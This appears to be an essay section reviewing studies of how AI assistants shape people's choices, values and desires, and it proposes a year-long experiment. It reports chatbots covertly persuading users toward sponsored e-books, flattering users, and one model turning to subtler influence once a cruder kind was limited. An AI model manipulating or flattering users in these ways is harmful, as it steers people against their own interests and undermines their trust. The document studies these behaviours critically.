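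Some researchers still want models to learn from approval. In *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences*, Gârbacea (2026) recommends that they learn continuously from each user's ratings, corrections and engagement. She accepts that this could lead to manipulation or entrench people's present values, but thinks universal safety limits can manage the risk. The booking experiment gives reason to doubt this, because limiting one kind of influence led the model to use a subtler kind.

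### Selling

In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) tested AI's ability to sell. They asked 2,012 frequent readers to choose an e-book to keep from a large catalogue, and secretly marked a random fifth of the books as sponsored. Some participants used an ordinary search page that listed sponsored books near the top. Others talked to one of five leading models, whose instructions varied.

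| Condition | Chose a sponsored book | Correctly identified sponsored books |
|---|---|---|
| Search page | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot that showed sponsored books first | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot with instructions to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot with instructions to persuade subtly | 40.7% | 9.5% |

The labels made no statistically significant difference to what people chose, which fits the failure of the warnings about flattery. The chatbot that only showed sponsored books first did not do significantly better than the search page. These models sold effectively when the researchers told them to, and similarly well whichever company had made them.

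The study also includes something close to a test of endorsement. Participants could keep their book or take a dollar, and most took the dollar. Salvi and colleagues then revealed which books were sponsored and let everyone choose again. The share who kept their book fell by about 5 percentage points in the three groups that had met a persuasive chatbot, compared with 1 point in the search group. Only about 35% had initially kept a book, so roughly one in seven of those people changed their minds. The researchers rightly conclude that people largely stood by their choices, but few had been attached to the book, and they decided within minutes.

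The persuasion was about which book to have. The participants were keen readers who already wanted books, and nobody measured whether they wanted more of them afterwards. Such an assistant might change which coat the woman who shops at night buys, but the study gives no evidence about whether it would make her want coats more.

Users have at least one easy defence against bias towards sponsored products. According to *Just Ask for a Table* (2026), adding a short request for a table to the prompt removed this bias in all twelve models tested, though the defence does not apply to harmful sponsored products. The remedy is rather Stoic because the user applies it herself and, as with Epictetus's exercises, has to remember to use it.

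Personal agents that buy things for their users would remove even the choice that Salvi's participants made. The nearest evidence comes from people who let Claude write messages to partners and relatives. In 0.018% of conversations, Sharma and colleagues found clear signs that the user had acted against their own values. Many of these users regretted the message at once, and some wrote, "It wasn't me." An agent's purchases could also mislead other systems. If an agent bought coats that its user didn't much want, a recommender trained on her purchases would predict that she liked coats.

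Advertisers' own measures are unlikely to show this. *LLMAdBench* (2026), a test of advertisements inside chatbot replies, asks people which version reads more smoothly, which they would be more likely to click and which feels less manipulative. None of its six questions is about whether they wanted the product beforehand or would be glad to have it later.

### How little of this is about desire

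The evidence suggests that an assistant with no special instructions flatters users more often than it tries to sell them things, but that it will sell when its operator wants it to. It seldom behaves like any of the ancient therapists, who expected to contradict their pupils. But nearly all these studies measured what people thought, whom they asked for advice or which product they chose. Kirk and colleagues came closest to measuring a desire, but it was for the AI itself. None of the studies tracked an ordinary want, such as one for clothes, money or admiration, over months of normal use.

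Studies of values are the next best evidence, and they disagree about how long changes last. In *Deflecting the Value Compass* (2026), people discussed dilemmas for up to ten minutes with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, which the researchers had told to help people reason without recommending anything. The conversations still moved people's priorities towards personal concerns, but only temporarily. This would disappoint a Stoic designer who hoped that an assistant with no position to promote would leave people's priorities unchanged. Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026), by contrast, report in *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* that the effects of short conversations can persist.

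There is also some evidence that people's wants stay stable. *PRISM-X* (2026) resurveyed people who had described in 2023 how they wanted AI to behave. By 2025 the share who used AI every day had risen from 5% to 32%, yet 92% agreed that their old description still fitted. People may agree too readily with a general statement they once wrote, and these statements were about AI, not their own lives. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that heavy use changes everything a person cares about.

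### The missing experiment

*Long-term Measurements* (2026) points out that people's goals can change considerably over months, while most methods of training and testing language models assume fixed preferences. An experiment on desires would have to follow the same people for much longer than four weeks and ask them both what has changed and what they think of the changes.

Researchers could start by asking people to list their wants, rate how strong each one is, and say which they would like to be stronger, weaker or gone. People would also judge a range of possible changes, such as caring less about money or more about clothes. This would take account of their views from before any influence began.

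The researchers would then randomly assign people to different assistants for a year. One might have ordinary training, another might have no training on user satisfaction, and a third might ask people to examine their reasons before it offered advice. Few people would give up AI for a year, so a group without it would be hard to keep. At random moments, everyone would report what they wanted just then and how strongly. The researchers would check these reports against records of how people spent their money and time.

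At the end of the year, people would stop using the assigned assistant for a month, to test whether any new want lasted without it. The researchers would question them again a year later. Each time, people would describe their wants afresh before seeing their original list, the relevant conversations and an explanation of what the developers had rewarded. Salvi and colleagues' second offer of the dollar is a small version of this step.

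The best candidate for a legitimate change would be one that people welcomed both beforehand and afterwards. People who had rejected it beforehand and approved of it only afterwards would be in Bob's position. Researchers who think AI should have no incentive to change people would mainly compare the assistants trained on satisfaction with those that were not. An Epicurean would look for wants that had grown without limit. A Stoic would ask whether people could state and defend the judgement behind each new want. A Sceptic would care most about how anxiously people held each new want.

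Such a study would be large but feasible. For an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.2 standard deviations, about the size of several effects in the sycophancy trials, roughly 400 people in each group would have to finish. If half dropped out over two years, a study with three groups would need 2,400 people at the start, fewer than the 3,534 whom Kirk and colleagues recruited for their two trials.

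It would be wrong to give people an assistant that tried to make them crave clothes. But with everyone's general consent, the researchers could use harmless wants and have the assistants mention birdwatching to half the people in each group and sketching to the other half. If both halves ended up equally pleased with the hobby they had heard about, their approval would be weak evidence about the hobby.
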